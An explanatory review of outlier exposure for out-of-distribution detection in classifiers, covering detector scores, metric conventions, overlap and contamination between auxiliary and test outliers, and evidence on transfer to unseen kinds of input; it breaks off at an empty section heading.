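# Whether outlier exposure generalizes to kinds of novelty absent from its auxiliary data

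## How outlier exposure works and how detectors are scored

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In use, it also receives pictures that belong to none of them, and by default it assigns those to a class too. Outlier exposure (OE) is a training method meant to lower the classifier's confidence on such pictures. While learning its ordinary task, the classifier also trains on images from outside its classes, called auxiliary outliers, and is penalized for favouring any class on them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gave the method its name and usual form.

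In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind the classifier was trained to sort. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source or class, and the number of possible OOD inputs is unlimited. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, gave that as a reason not to retrain on outliers at all. OE does retrain on some outliers, so its usefulness depends on whether the effect carries over to unseen outliers, meaning kinds absent from the auxiliary data. Most of the evidence on this concerns image classifiers. Research on anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition addresses much the same problem, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the idea of training on auxiliary outliers under more than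 one name, including "background modeling".

### Why a classifier can be confident about an input of no known class

The final layer of a neural classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so no probability is assigned to "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that they also become lopsided quickly, because the exponential grows so fast. Logits of 2.08, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and doubling the logits raises the top probability to 0.97. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier's average confidence was 91%.

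Training a classifier favours features that separate its classes from one another, and those features need not separate the classes from everything else. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier of cats and dogs, which may be confident about an aeroplane if it happens to share a feature that tells cats from dogs. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Cats and dogs are easy enough to tell apart, but training had not required the network to do so, and the dogs landed among the cats in its internal features. A detector that measured distance in those features did barely better than guessing.

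*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's top probability goes to 1 as almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number. ReLU networks are a common family whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, within each. Once the multiplier is large enough, the scaled input stays in a single region. The gaps between the logits then grow linearly with the multiplier, which pushes the top probability toward 1.

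Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images and is only suggestive there. Still, when Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images in this way and brought them back into the valid pixel range, ordinary classifiers were more than 95% confident on nearly all of them.

### From confidence to a detector

Outliers can be detected even when a classifier is confident on them, provided it is reliably more confident on ID data, and to a fair extent it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier gives its top class, as a sign of an outlier. One of their classifiers was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its MSP averaged 72% on photographs of scenes, which was still far enough below its values on ID images to separate the two groups well.

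A detector needs a threshold to turn its score into a decision. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) choose the threshold using only ID data, so that a high fraction of ID inputs pass. Suppose 950 of 1,000 held-out ID images have an MSP above 0.62. With the threshold at 0.62, the system classifies inputs that score higher and abstains on the rest, perhaps handing them to a person. It will abstain on about 5% of ID inputs regardless of the outliers, but the share of outliers it catches depends on how they score. Liu and colleagues show a photograph of a house number that almost any threshold would miss, because a CIFAR-10 classifier gave it an MSP of 0.99. They propose the energy score instead, which they compute from the raw logits.

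### The training objective

OE can keep the MSP detector exactly as it is and change the classifier underneath. Hendrycks and colleagues minimise the sum of two terms:

loss = average of −log p_y(x) over ID examples + λ × average of H(U; p(x′)) over auxiliary outliers

Here x is an ID image with correct class y, x′ is an auxiliary outlier, and the logarithm is the natural one. The ID term is the ordinary cross-entropy that classifiers minimise anyway. In the outlier term, U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and the cross-entropy is

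H(U; p) = −(1/K) × (log p₁ + … + log p_K)

The weight λ sets how much the outliers count in training. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values using separate validation outliers, such as scrambled or colour-inverted ID images, to avoid tuning the method to the test data.

Suppose a three-class classifier predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on an auxiliary outlier. The loss is −(log 0.8 + log 0.1 + log 0.1)/3, or about 1.61. A more confident prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a loss of about 3.08, while the uniform prediction has the lowest possible loss, log 3, or about 1.10. If training moves the prediction from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to uniform, the MSP falls from 0.8 to its minimum of about 0.33, because the largest of K probabilities is never below 1/K. With ten classes, the minimum is 0.1.

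The derivative of the outlier loss with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K, which in the example is about +0.47 for the top class and −0.23 for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore lowers the top logit and raises the rest, with the gradient shrinking as the logits become equal. Training on an ID image instead favors a high logit for its correct class. Both objectives update the same weights, so a network can meet both only if it computes something that differs between the ID images and the auxiliary outliers.

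In most of the image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues took a trained classifier and fine-tuned it with this loss for ten more passes through the ID data. The auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10 were small photographs scraped from the web, excluding any that appear in the CIFAR datasets, though this exclusion may not make the test outliers truly unseen. Fine-tuning raised the classification error on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, and improved detection on average for every classifier they tried. They also tried adding an extra class for rejected inputs, but found it less competitive than spreading the probability over the known classes.

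### Scoring a detector

One of the two measures that recur throughout this literature is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input. With MSP, a lower MSP counts as a higher outlier score. Suppose four ID images have MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three outliers have MSPs of 0.97, 0.70 and 0.50. The outlier has the lower MSP in eight of the twelve possible pairs of one outlier and one ID image, so the AUROC is 67%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

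AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on how rare outliers are. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it can slightly overstate how well a detector will work when only one input in ten thousand is an outlier. AUROC does depend on which ID images are in the test. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and some of the photographs fit several labels at once. A classifier may reasonably divide its probability among those labels, so low confidence can mean either that an input fits more than one known class or that it fits none. When Li and colleagues tested detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty on these photographs against a set of images from other classes, the detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

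FPR95 is an error rate measured at a fixed threshold, but papers define it in two ways. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, then measure the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags. Liang and colleagues set it so that 95% of ID inputs pass, then measure the share of outliers that also pass. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues follow Liang's convention, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives it as the usual definition. The difference is easy to miss because lower is better under both definitions.

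The difference between the two conventions can be large. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) computed both versions for the same plain CIFAR-10 classifier. It let through 51.70% of outliers when 95% of ID inputs passed, and raised false alarms on 30.84% of ID inputs when it caught 95% of outliers. They also point out that papers switch between the two conventions without explanation, even when citing one another. For example, a plain MSP detector for CIFAR-10 scores 34.9% in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues and 51.04% in the one by Liu and colleagues, but the gap doesn't show that one detector is better. The papers also use different test outliers, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the convention.

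Someone running a detector could set the threshold in advance only with Liang's version, because that threshold can be computed from ID data alone. Hendrycks's version requires the outliers themselves, since its threshold is the one that catches 95% of them. It is still useful in practice because it measures how many false alarms come with near-complete detection.

### Kinds of novelty, and two distances

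The difficulty of detection depends heavily on the type of input. Near-OOD inputs come from new classes that look much like the known ones, such as a new bird species for a bird classifier. Far-OOD inputs differ plainly from the known classes in content and appearance, such as digits for an animal classifier. Under covariate shift, the class is known but the conditions have changed, as in a blurred photograph of a dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts the blurred dog as ID because the classifier should still label it a dog, so a detector that flags it has made a mistake.

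The border between near and far is partly a matter of convention. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues draw it by content, counting other small photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. They found no clean way to do that for ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, and instead sorted the test sets by how difficult they are for existing detectors. Because "near" there amounts to "difficult", it would be circular to explain a poor result on the near sets by their nearness.

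Both labels describe the distance from a test input to the known classes. The distance from the test input to the auxiliary outliers is a separate quantity, and the two can vary independently. Consider an animal classifier whose auxiliary outliers are photographs of furniture and vehicles:

- A photograph of a van is far from the known classes and close to the auxiliary outliers.
- A handwritten digit is far from both.
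- A wolf, if the classifier has a class for dogs and none for wolves, is close to the known classes and far from the auxiliary outliers.
- With foxes and coyotes added to the auxiliary outliers, the same wolf is close to both.

Distance to the known classes matters for any detector, with or without OE. Liang and colleagues estimated it statistically for whole datasets, and their detector, which uses no auxiliary outliers in training, tended to do worse as the distance shrank. Distance to the auxiliary outliers matters because of OE, and it affects how to interpret a good result. If this classifier detects vans well, it may only have learned about vans. Detecting digits well is better evidence that OE generalized, but digits may already have been easy to detect, so the result has to be compared with the same classifier's result before OE. There is no agreed way to measure either distance,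 and the same datasets can rank differently depending on whether the measure uses pixel statistics, a network's internal features or the meanings of the labels.

### What the loss leaves open

An early method related to OE shows how unevenly the effect can generalize. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give uniform predictions on artificial noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. Their penalty was the log of the top probability, which differs slightly from OE's penalty but is also minimized by the uniform prediction. They measured the average MSP on several kinds of image.

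| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise as the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 0.949 | 0.946 |
| Noise of the kind used in training | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects and animals) | 0.764 | 0.761 |
| ImageNet photographs, without classes similar to CIFAR-10's | 0.757 | 0.749 |
| Classroom scenes | 0.738 | 0.735 |

Training lowered the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on noise to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. The MSP also fell by more than half on house numbers, which are not noise, but it hardly changed on the other unfamiliar photographs. Those include classrooms, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in the known classes, so distance from the known classes does not explain the pattern.

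Hendrycks and colleagues used real photographs as outliers partly because noise is a crude choice. But with any auxiliary collection, a network can reach a low loss in different ways. One network could learn what its known classes look like and spread its probability evenly across them for every other image. Another could learn some quirk of the auxiliary outliers, respond only to that, and remain as confident as before about every other unfamiliar image. The two would be indistinguishable on the training data. The loss constrains predictions only on the ID data and the training outliers, so a low loss doesn't guarantee lower confidence on other outliers.

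## When a test outlier is truly absent from the auxiliary data

A detector's success on a test outlier is evidence of generalization only if the classifier had not already learned about that kind of input from the auxiliary data. Papers use the word "unseen" for conditions that vary widely in strictness. The weakest requires only that the test outliers share no images with the auxiliary data, while the strictest requires that they be unusual in a wholly different way from the auxiliary data.

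One common test is a hard case for nearly all of these conditions. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to detect images from CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with its own. The auxiliary outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a 2008 collection of 32×32 photographs from the web. Zhang and colleagues point out that both CIFAR datasets are subsets of that collection.

| Condition | What it requires | CIFAR-100 as the test, Tiny Images as the auxiliary data |
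|---|---|---|
| No shared images | No test picture is also an auxiliary outlier | Met once the CIFAR images are gone from the auxiliary data |
| No shared classes | The auxiliary data also contain no other pictures of the test classes | Met only if every other picture of a CIFAR-100 class goes too |
| No shared source or style | The two sets also come from different collections and differ in format, framing or processing | Not met, because both come from one collection |
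| No shared type of shift | The test outliers also differ from the ID data in another way | Not met, because in both sets the novelty lies in what the picture shows |

Each row adds to the ones above it, since a new source can easily contain old classes. For example, CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class, and almost any large photo-sharing site has photos of pickup trucks.

### From removing images to removing classes

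Hendrycks and colleagues removed from Tiny Images every example that appears in either CIFAR dataset and described the remainder as disjoint from the test data. The images are disjoint, but the classes presumably are not. The two CIFAR datasets hold only 120,000 images, about 0.15% of the collection, and the rest presumably includes many more images of the same classes. A network trained to make low-confidence predictions on auxiliary pickup trucks will probably do the same on those in CIFAR-100, but through ordinary recognition rather than generalization to an unseen kind of outlier.

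The remaining images probably also show cats, ships and other classes that a CIFAR-10 classifier should recognize, and the outlier term pushes the classifier towards uniform predictions on them. Removing whole classes prevents this harm to training and also keeps pictures of the test outlier classes from inflating the results.

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han took their auxiliary data from a subset of 300,000 Tiny Images that has no examples from the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the scene datasets Places and LSUN. In one test, a network trained on a few CIFAR-10 classes had to detect images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes. With the largest logit as the score, the AUROC was 91.81% after ordinary training and 98.20% after OE. The training schedules also differed, so OE may not account for the whole gain, but the result suggests that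 OE can help detect CIFAR-100 classes absent from the auxiliary data.

Overlap does not guarantee a gain either. In the 2018 experiments, OE raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 from 87.9% to 93.3%. With the same auxiliary data, filtered the same way, it raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 only from 75.4% to 75.7%, so any pictures of CIFAR-10 classes left in the data helped little.

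### When a shared source gives the outlier away

Two sets of images with no class in common can still look alike in resolution, framing or compression. This matters when the auxiliary and test outliers share a source and the ID images come from elsewhere, because a classifier can then catch the test outliers by recognizing the source, regardless of what they show. If all three come from one collection, as with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images, the classifier can't use the source to separate outliers from ID images. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider it an advantage that CIFAR-100 differs so little in style from CIFAR-10.

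Two papers give some reason to think that classifiers take this shortcut. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that when the auxiliary outliers come from a different dataset than the ID data, a model tends to overfit the stylistic difference between them. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly found that detection on text improved significantly once they preprocessed the auxiliary text to be closer to the ID text. They suggest that a network may otherwise meet the training objective using easy cues.

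*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that fit this account. The known classes were those of CIFAR-10, and the auxiliary outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of shrunken ImageNet photographs. The figures below are the share of outliers that pass when 95% of ID images pass.

| Test set | MSP without OE | MSP with OE |
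|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 53.60% | 0.00% |
| iSUN | 56.79% | 0.00% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.55% | 0.99% |
| Textures | 59.27% | 21.81% |
| Places365 | 60.77% | 44.86% |

LSUN and Places365 both consist of scenes, so content is an unlikely explanation for the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues leave the resized LSUN images out of their benchmark because obvious artifacts make them trivial to detect. The Tiny ImageNet photographs were also shrunk, and the classifier may have learned to recognize some trace of that. Resizing can't be the only explanation, because the cropped LSUN images became almost as easy to detect. Still, the choice of test sets clearly affects the average share of outliers that OE lets through, which is about 14% over all five sets and about 23% without the two with perfect scores.

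Auxiliary outliers from a different source had the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with the 300,000 Tiny Images, its AUROC on resized LSUN images fell from 79.60% to 73.10%. They used different known classes and a different network, so the contrast is only suggestive.

One way to remove the style cue is to take outliers from the ID collection itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) reviewed ImageNet validation photographs that an earlier relabelling effort could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that clearly show something else. These photographs went through the same collection process as the ID images, and no combination of classifier and detector tested had an FPR95 below 51%. For the best supervised methods, the rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, a test set whose images come from elsewhere.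 The missing style cue may explain some of that difference, but these outliers are also unusually easy to mistake for known classes, since people had once accepted each of them as a member of one.

Tests within a single source also have a weakness, because outliers in the field rarely have the same format as the training data. In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) object for this reason to splitting one set of sensor recordings by label, which assumes identical sensing conditions for known and new classes.

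### A different type of shift

True absence from the auxiliary data is the strictest condition and the vaguest, because there is no agreed list of the ways an input can be unusual. Handwritten digits are a fairly clear example when a classifier's training images and auxiliary outliers are all natural photographs. Li and colleagues found that OE improved detection on most of their tests with new classes but not on handwritten digits. They think this is probably because the digits differ so much from natural images.

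Faulty equipment is another example. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) made synthetic images unlike real photographs to expose weaknesses that could matter after something like a camera failure. A surprising number of detectors had trouble with these supposedly easy images, especially detectors that did well on natural photographs. The detectors worked on already trained classifiers, so the result does not bear directly on OE, but it shows that success on one type of shift is a poor guide to success on another, even one that looks easier to a person.

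### How OpenOOD separated training and test outliers

Benchmarks have not always met even the condition that training and test outliers share no classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, from 2022, some categories appeared in both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in the next version that this had silently turned detection into a "trivial supervised classification problem".

Version 1.5 requires that the two sets of categories not overlap. For classifiers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues built a new auxiliary set called TIN-597. They started with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and removed the 200 that make up Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets. They then removed another 203 as relevant to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which left 597. They judged relevance using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links each group to broader and narrower ones.

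TIN-597 removes the obvious overlap but does not meet the stricter conditions. Its images and Tiny ImageNet's both come from ImageNet, while the CIFAR images come from Tiny Images, so a classifier could use the source as a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's best near-OOD result to TIN-597's similarity to Tiny ImageNet.

Some shared classes may remain as well. The benchmark also tests on Textures, a collection of patterned surfaces. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that four of its categories, including honeycomb, coincide with ImageNet-1K classes. The WordNet filter was aimed at CIFAR, so it would not have targeted honeycombs in the auxiliary data.

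Version 1.5 provides auxiliary outliers for a 200-class subset of ImageNet (the other 800 classes) but none for the full ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues had difficulty finding images that did not overlap with the test outliers, and no method that trains on outliers had shown success at that scale.

### How much overlap inflates a score

The direct way to measure the inflation would be to train the same classifier twice, once with the test classes in the auxiliary data and once with other classes in their place. Zhang and colleagues do not report such an experiment. Comparing scores from the two versions of OpenOOD would not settle it either, because version 1.5 changed several other things:

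- It revised the test sets.
- It kept the outliers for validation separate from those for training and testing.
- It fixed bugs in the implementations.
- On all but the largest benchmark, it averaged three training runs, where the first version had reported one.

It is at least possible to work out how the inflation would behave. AUROC is an average over outliers, so if a share s of the test outliers belongs to classes in the auxiliary data, then

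overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on shared classes) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on new classes)

Suppose 40% of the test outliers belong to shared classes, and the detector scores 98% on those and 80% on the rest. The overall score is 87.2%, which is about seven points too high as an estimate for new classes. By the same formula, overlap does not inflate the score if the detector does no better on the shared classes than on the new ones, as may have happened when the CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on CIFAR-10.

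Reporting the two groups separately would show the size of the effect for any one classifier. It would not quite replace the experiment with two training runs, because the shared classes might be easier anyway.

### Known objects in the outlier test sets

Overlap between the test outliers and the known classes causes a different error. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD for ImageNet-1K only if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each of twelve test sets and, after excluding unclear cases, found images containing known objects in every set.

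| Test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 OpenSet Classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures, without four overlapping categories | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the labels overlap. Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. Other images have labels that don't overlap but still contain a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife or an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

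The problem is severe in test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K. Both take their classes from WordNet, and some classes in one are broader or narrower versions of classes in the other, so removing the 1,000 known classes by name isn't enough. For example, taking out "vulture" leaves in "king vulture". The "police dog" class mostly contains pictures of German shepherds, although WordNet does not list it as a parent or child of any other dog class. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set for ImageNet-1K requires checking the images by hand, as they did for NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

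Contamination of this kind usually makes detectors look worse than they are. A detector that rejected every real outlier but accepted 95% of the Places images containing known objects, as it would any other ID images, would have a measured FPR95 of about 57%. Real detectors miss many objects in backgrounds, so the distortion tends to be smaller, but it is still large. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four popular test sets, the share of outliers that two detectors accepted as ID fell substantially, in some cases by more than half.

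It also penalizes good classifiers in particular. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A strong classifier confidently recognized the oranges, which are a known class, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker classifier predicted squirrel monkey with low confidence, which the test counted as a successful detection.

For OE, the same contamination can push scores the other way. OpenOOD's 200-class benchmark uses the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes as auxiliary outliers and SSB-hard as a test set. According to the audit, 41.6% of SSB-hard images show one of the 1,000 classes. If those images are spread evenly over the classes, which nobody has checked, about a third of SSB-hard shows classes that the network trained on as outliers, even though the labels are disjoint. Images in NINCO, the benchmark's other near-OOD set, show none of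 the 1,000 classes, so a gain from OE on NINCO is better evidence of generalization than an equal gain on SSB-hard.

### Tuning on the test outliers

Information about the test can also leak in through the choice of a detector's settings, even if no test image enters the training data. Zhang and colleagues list several methods, including the detector by Liang and colleagues, whose developers tuned the settings or trained the model using the same outliers they later tested on. The resulting scores are too optimistic, because someone who meets a new kind of outlier in practice has no examples of it to use for tuning.

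Validation outliers avoid this, though they too vary in how separate they are from the test outliers. For its CIFAR benchmarks, OpenOOD v1.5 takes validation outliers from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and tests on the other Tiny ImageNet classes, so the two sets share a source. Hendrycks and colleagues were stricter, using only noise and damaged in-distribution images for validation.

The auxiliary collection is a setting the researcher chooses, and Hendrycks and colleagues noticed early on that this choice affects how well a detector handles unseen outliers. Wang and colleagues got clearly better results with the 300,000 Tiny Images than with YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million web images. A researcher who tries several collections and reports the one with the best test score has tuned on the test outliers, even if the collection and the test outliers share no classes.

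### Pretraining on the "new" classes

Filtering the auxiliary data doesn't change what the network has already learned. Many current image classifiers are pretrained on a much larger collection before they learn the known classes. Of the eight supervised models that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, five were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard takes its 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, so such a model may well have been trained on labeled examples of the test classes, even though its final list of labels omits them.

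Seeing the test classes during pretraining is different from having them among the auxiliary outliers. Pretraining can teach the network features that distinguish a king vulture from other vultures, which a later detector can use, but it doesn't teach the network to make low-confidence predictions on king vultures. Bitterwolf and colleagues confirmed that pretraining on larger datasets generally helps detection, and that the type of pretraining matters a lot. Comparing ready-made models can't show whether the benefit comes from having seen the test classes or simply from better features.

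With web-scale pretraining, it is hard to know which images a network was trained on. Wang and colleagues applied OE to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Their auxiliary outliers were the 15 million images in YFCC-15M, which had already been part of CLIP's pretraining. They found no clear relation between detection performance and the distance from the test outliers to the auxiliary data. Their explanation is that CLIP had first learned useful features from these images, and OE then damaged those features by treating the same images as outliers. If that is right, the experiment provides little evidence about how distance matters when the auxiliary outliers are new to the network.

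CLIP can also take outliers as words. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) used class names from ImageNet-21K as outliers, after removing every name that overlapped with the known classes or any of the test sets. The filtering was careful, but it applied only to the labels and not to CLIP's pretraining data.

### ImageNet-21K as auxiliary data

ImageNet-21K is an attractive source of auxiliary outliers for ImageNet-1K because it is large, varied and similar in style, but SSB-hard is drawn from it. If a model trains on all of ImageNet-21K and is then tested on SSB-hard, the test outliers overlap with the auxiliary data, as in the first OpenOOD benchmark. Removing the 980 SSB-hard categories by name would not fully solve the problem, because WordNet classes are nested.

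Shen and colleagues used a processed version called ImageNet-21K-P and describe no filtering by class. They tested on iNaturalist plants, Textures and two collections of scenes, SUN and Places. Because they did not test on SSB-hard, they avoid the most obvious overlap. However, their "near-OOD" scores are averages for SUN and Places, so they are not comparable with OpenOOD's near-OOD scores, which are based on SSB-hard and NINCO.

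RecOE, the paper's new method, compares how well two learned sets of features reconstruct an input, one fitted to the ID data and the other to the auxiliary outliers. Its best result was on iNaturalist, where it let through 7.85% of outliers. ImageNet-21K contains many plants, so shared classes may have helped. They can't be the only reason, because two other OE methods that Shen and colleagues ran in the same setting let through 44.25% and 50.42%. RecOE may make more use of any overlap than the other two methods do, because it explicitly models what the auxiliary outliers look like.

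Shen and colleagues also tested a much narrower auxiliary collection than ImageNet-21K, using 100 ImageNet-1K classes as the known ones and 800 others as the auxiliary outliers. RecOE had a higher AUROC than ordinary OE with ImageNet-21K (91.06% against 81.58%), but a lower one with the narrower collection (80.78% against 85.78%), although its FPR95 was still lower than ordinary OE's. The number of known classes also changed, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the auxiliary data alone. Still, it is a reason to be careful about ranking OE methods using a single auxiliary collection, particularly one as broad as ImageNet-21K.

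## Evidence that detection transfers to clearly different inputs

The claim that OE generalizes to unseen outliers goes back to 2018, when Hendrycks and colleagues trained five image classifiers and three text classifiers, each with a single auxiliary collection. They tested each classifier on eight to ten sets of outliers from other sources. They averaged every result over ten runs and set λ, the weight of the outlier term, without using test outliers. The auxiliary collections shared no images with the test sets, although some classes probably overlapped.

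### Average gains in 2018

The table gives the AUROC of the MSP detector before and after OE. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, which the classifier sorts by digit, and Places365 covers 365 kinds of scene. "ImageNet-22K" is the full ImageNet collection minus the images in ImageNet-1K. The last column excludes the artificial test sets, which consist of random noise and computer-drawn blobs.

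| Known classes | Auxiliary outliers | All test sets | Without noise and blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Tiny Images | 98.0% → 100.0% | 97.6% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 89.3% → 97.8% | 89.0% → 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 73.1% → 87.9% | 73.1% → 83.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% → 92.2% | 75.0% → 99.2% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% → 90.6% | 74.1% → 88.2% |

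The artificial sets make up about a third of the tests, so they strongly affect the averages. Without them, the gain shrinks from 24 points to 14 for Places365 and from 15 to 10 for CIFAR-100, but both are still large improvements. The result for Tiny ImageNet gets better when they are excluded.

The text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia as auxiliary outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues reported FPR90, the share of ID texts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 90% of outliers. With outlier exposure, FPR90 fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages by topic (20 Newsgroups), from 43.5% to 0.8% for one that sorts questions by type (TREC), and from 74.9% to 27.3% for one that labels film reviews as positive or negative (SST).

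OE also helped detectors that do not use a classifier's confidence. PixelCNN++ estimates how probable an image is, so a low probability should indicate an outlier. After training on CIFAR-10, it assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, which gave an AUROC of 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues then fine-tuned it with a loss that requires ID images to be more probable than auxiliary outliers by a set margin. The AUROC on house numbers rose to 75.8%, and the average over all test sets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. For a word-level language model, the average rose from 81.2% to 99.2%.

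### The test sets that gained most and least

The biggest gains were on blobs, where AUROC rose from 41.9% to 100% for the Places365 classifier and from 48.2% to 100% for the Tiny ImageNet classifier. Before OE, both classifiers tended to be more confident about blobs than about their own known classes.

Outlier exposure hardly improved detection on some test sets. When the Places365 classifier had to detect 69 kinds of scene that were not among its 365, its AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%, and its false alarm rate at 95% detection did not fall. The CIFAR-100 classifier also improved very little at detecting CIFAR-10 images. These small gains are perhaps unsurprising, because in both cases the outliers are new classes close to the known ones.

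A failure on noise is harder to explain. In one test set, every pixel value is randomly set to one of two extremes, so the images look nothing like photographs of objects. Outlier exposure raised the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC on this set only from 62.0% to 65.1%. The Places365 classifier, trained with the same auxiliary collection, improved from 47.7% to 90.2% on this kind of noise. So transfer to a given kind of input depends on the classifier and its known classes as well as on the auxiliary outliers.

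The weakness on noise may come partly from the MSP score, which uses only the top class's probability, while OE trains the whole distribution to be uniform on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues also scored inputs by the outlier loss itself, which treats a prediction closer to uniform as stronger evidence of an outlier. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier on ordinary Gaussian noise, this raised the AUROC after OE from 76.5% to 97.1%. The network had learned to respond differently to the noise, but much of that difference did not show up in MSP.

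Among the text results, the film-review classifier had the largest gain on restaurant reviews from Yelp, where its AUROC rose from 54.2% to 92.7%. It also improved from 54.3% to 85.9% on IMDB, another collection of film reviews. The IMDB gain counts as a success in the benchmark, but a classifier of film reviews should arguably accept film reviews from elsewhere. Because the subject is the same, the network presumably responded to the style or formatting of the text.

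### House numbers, emojis and letters

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from the SVHN classifier. Its auxiliary outliers were mostly natural photographs, while its test sets included emojis, other icons and photographed letters. Hendrycks and colleagues removed number icons, and letters that could be mistaken for digits, such as "O" and "l". Outlier exposure lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 11.4% to 0.3% on the icons and from 6.4% to 0.1% on the letters.

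Letters look much more like house numbers than like typical auxiliary photographs, so a network that had only learned to recognize natural scenes should have failed to detect them. Icons are drawings that differ from both the in-distribution images and most of the auxiliary data.

There are two reasons for caution. The test was fairly easy, since plain MSP already had an AUROC of 96.4% on the icons and 97.9% on the letters. OE made detection nearly perfect, but this is less impressive than the same result would be from a poor baseline. Also, the auxiliary data may have contained some letters and icons, because the filtering of Tiny Images removed only the CIFAR images. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) searched the same collection for useful outliers, and one of the images they found showed stylized text.

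### When the network memorizes its outliers

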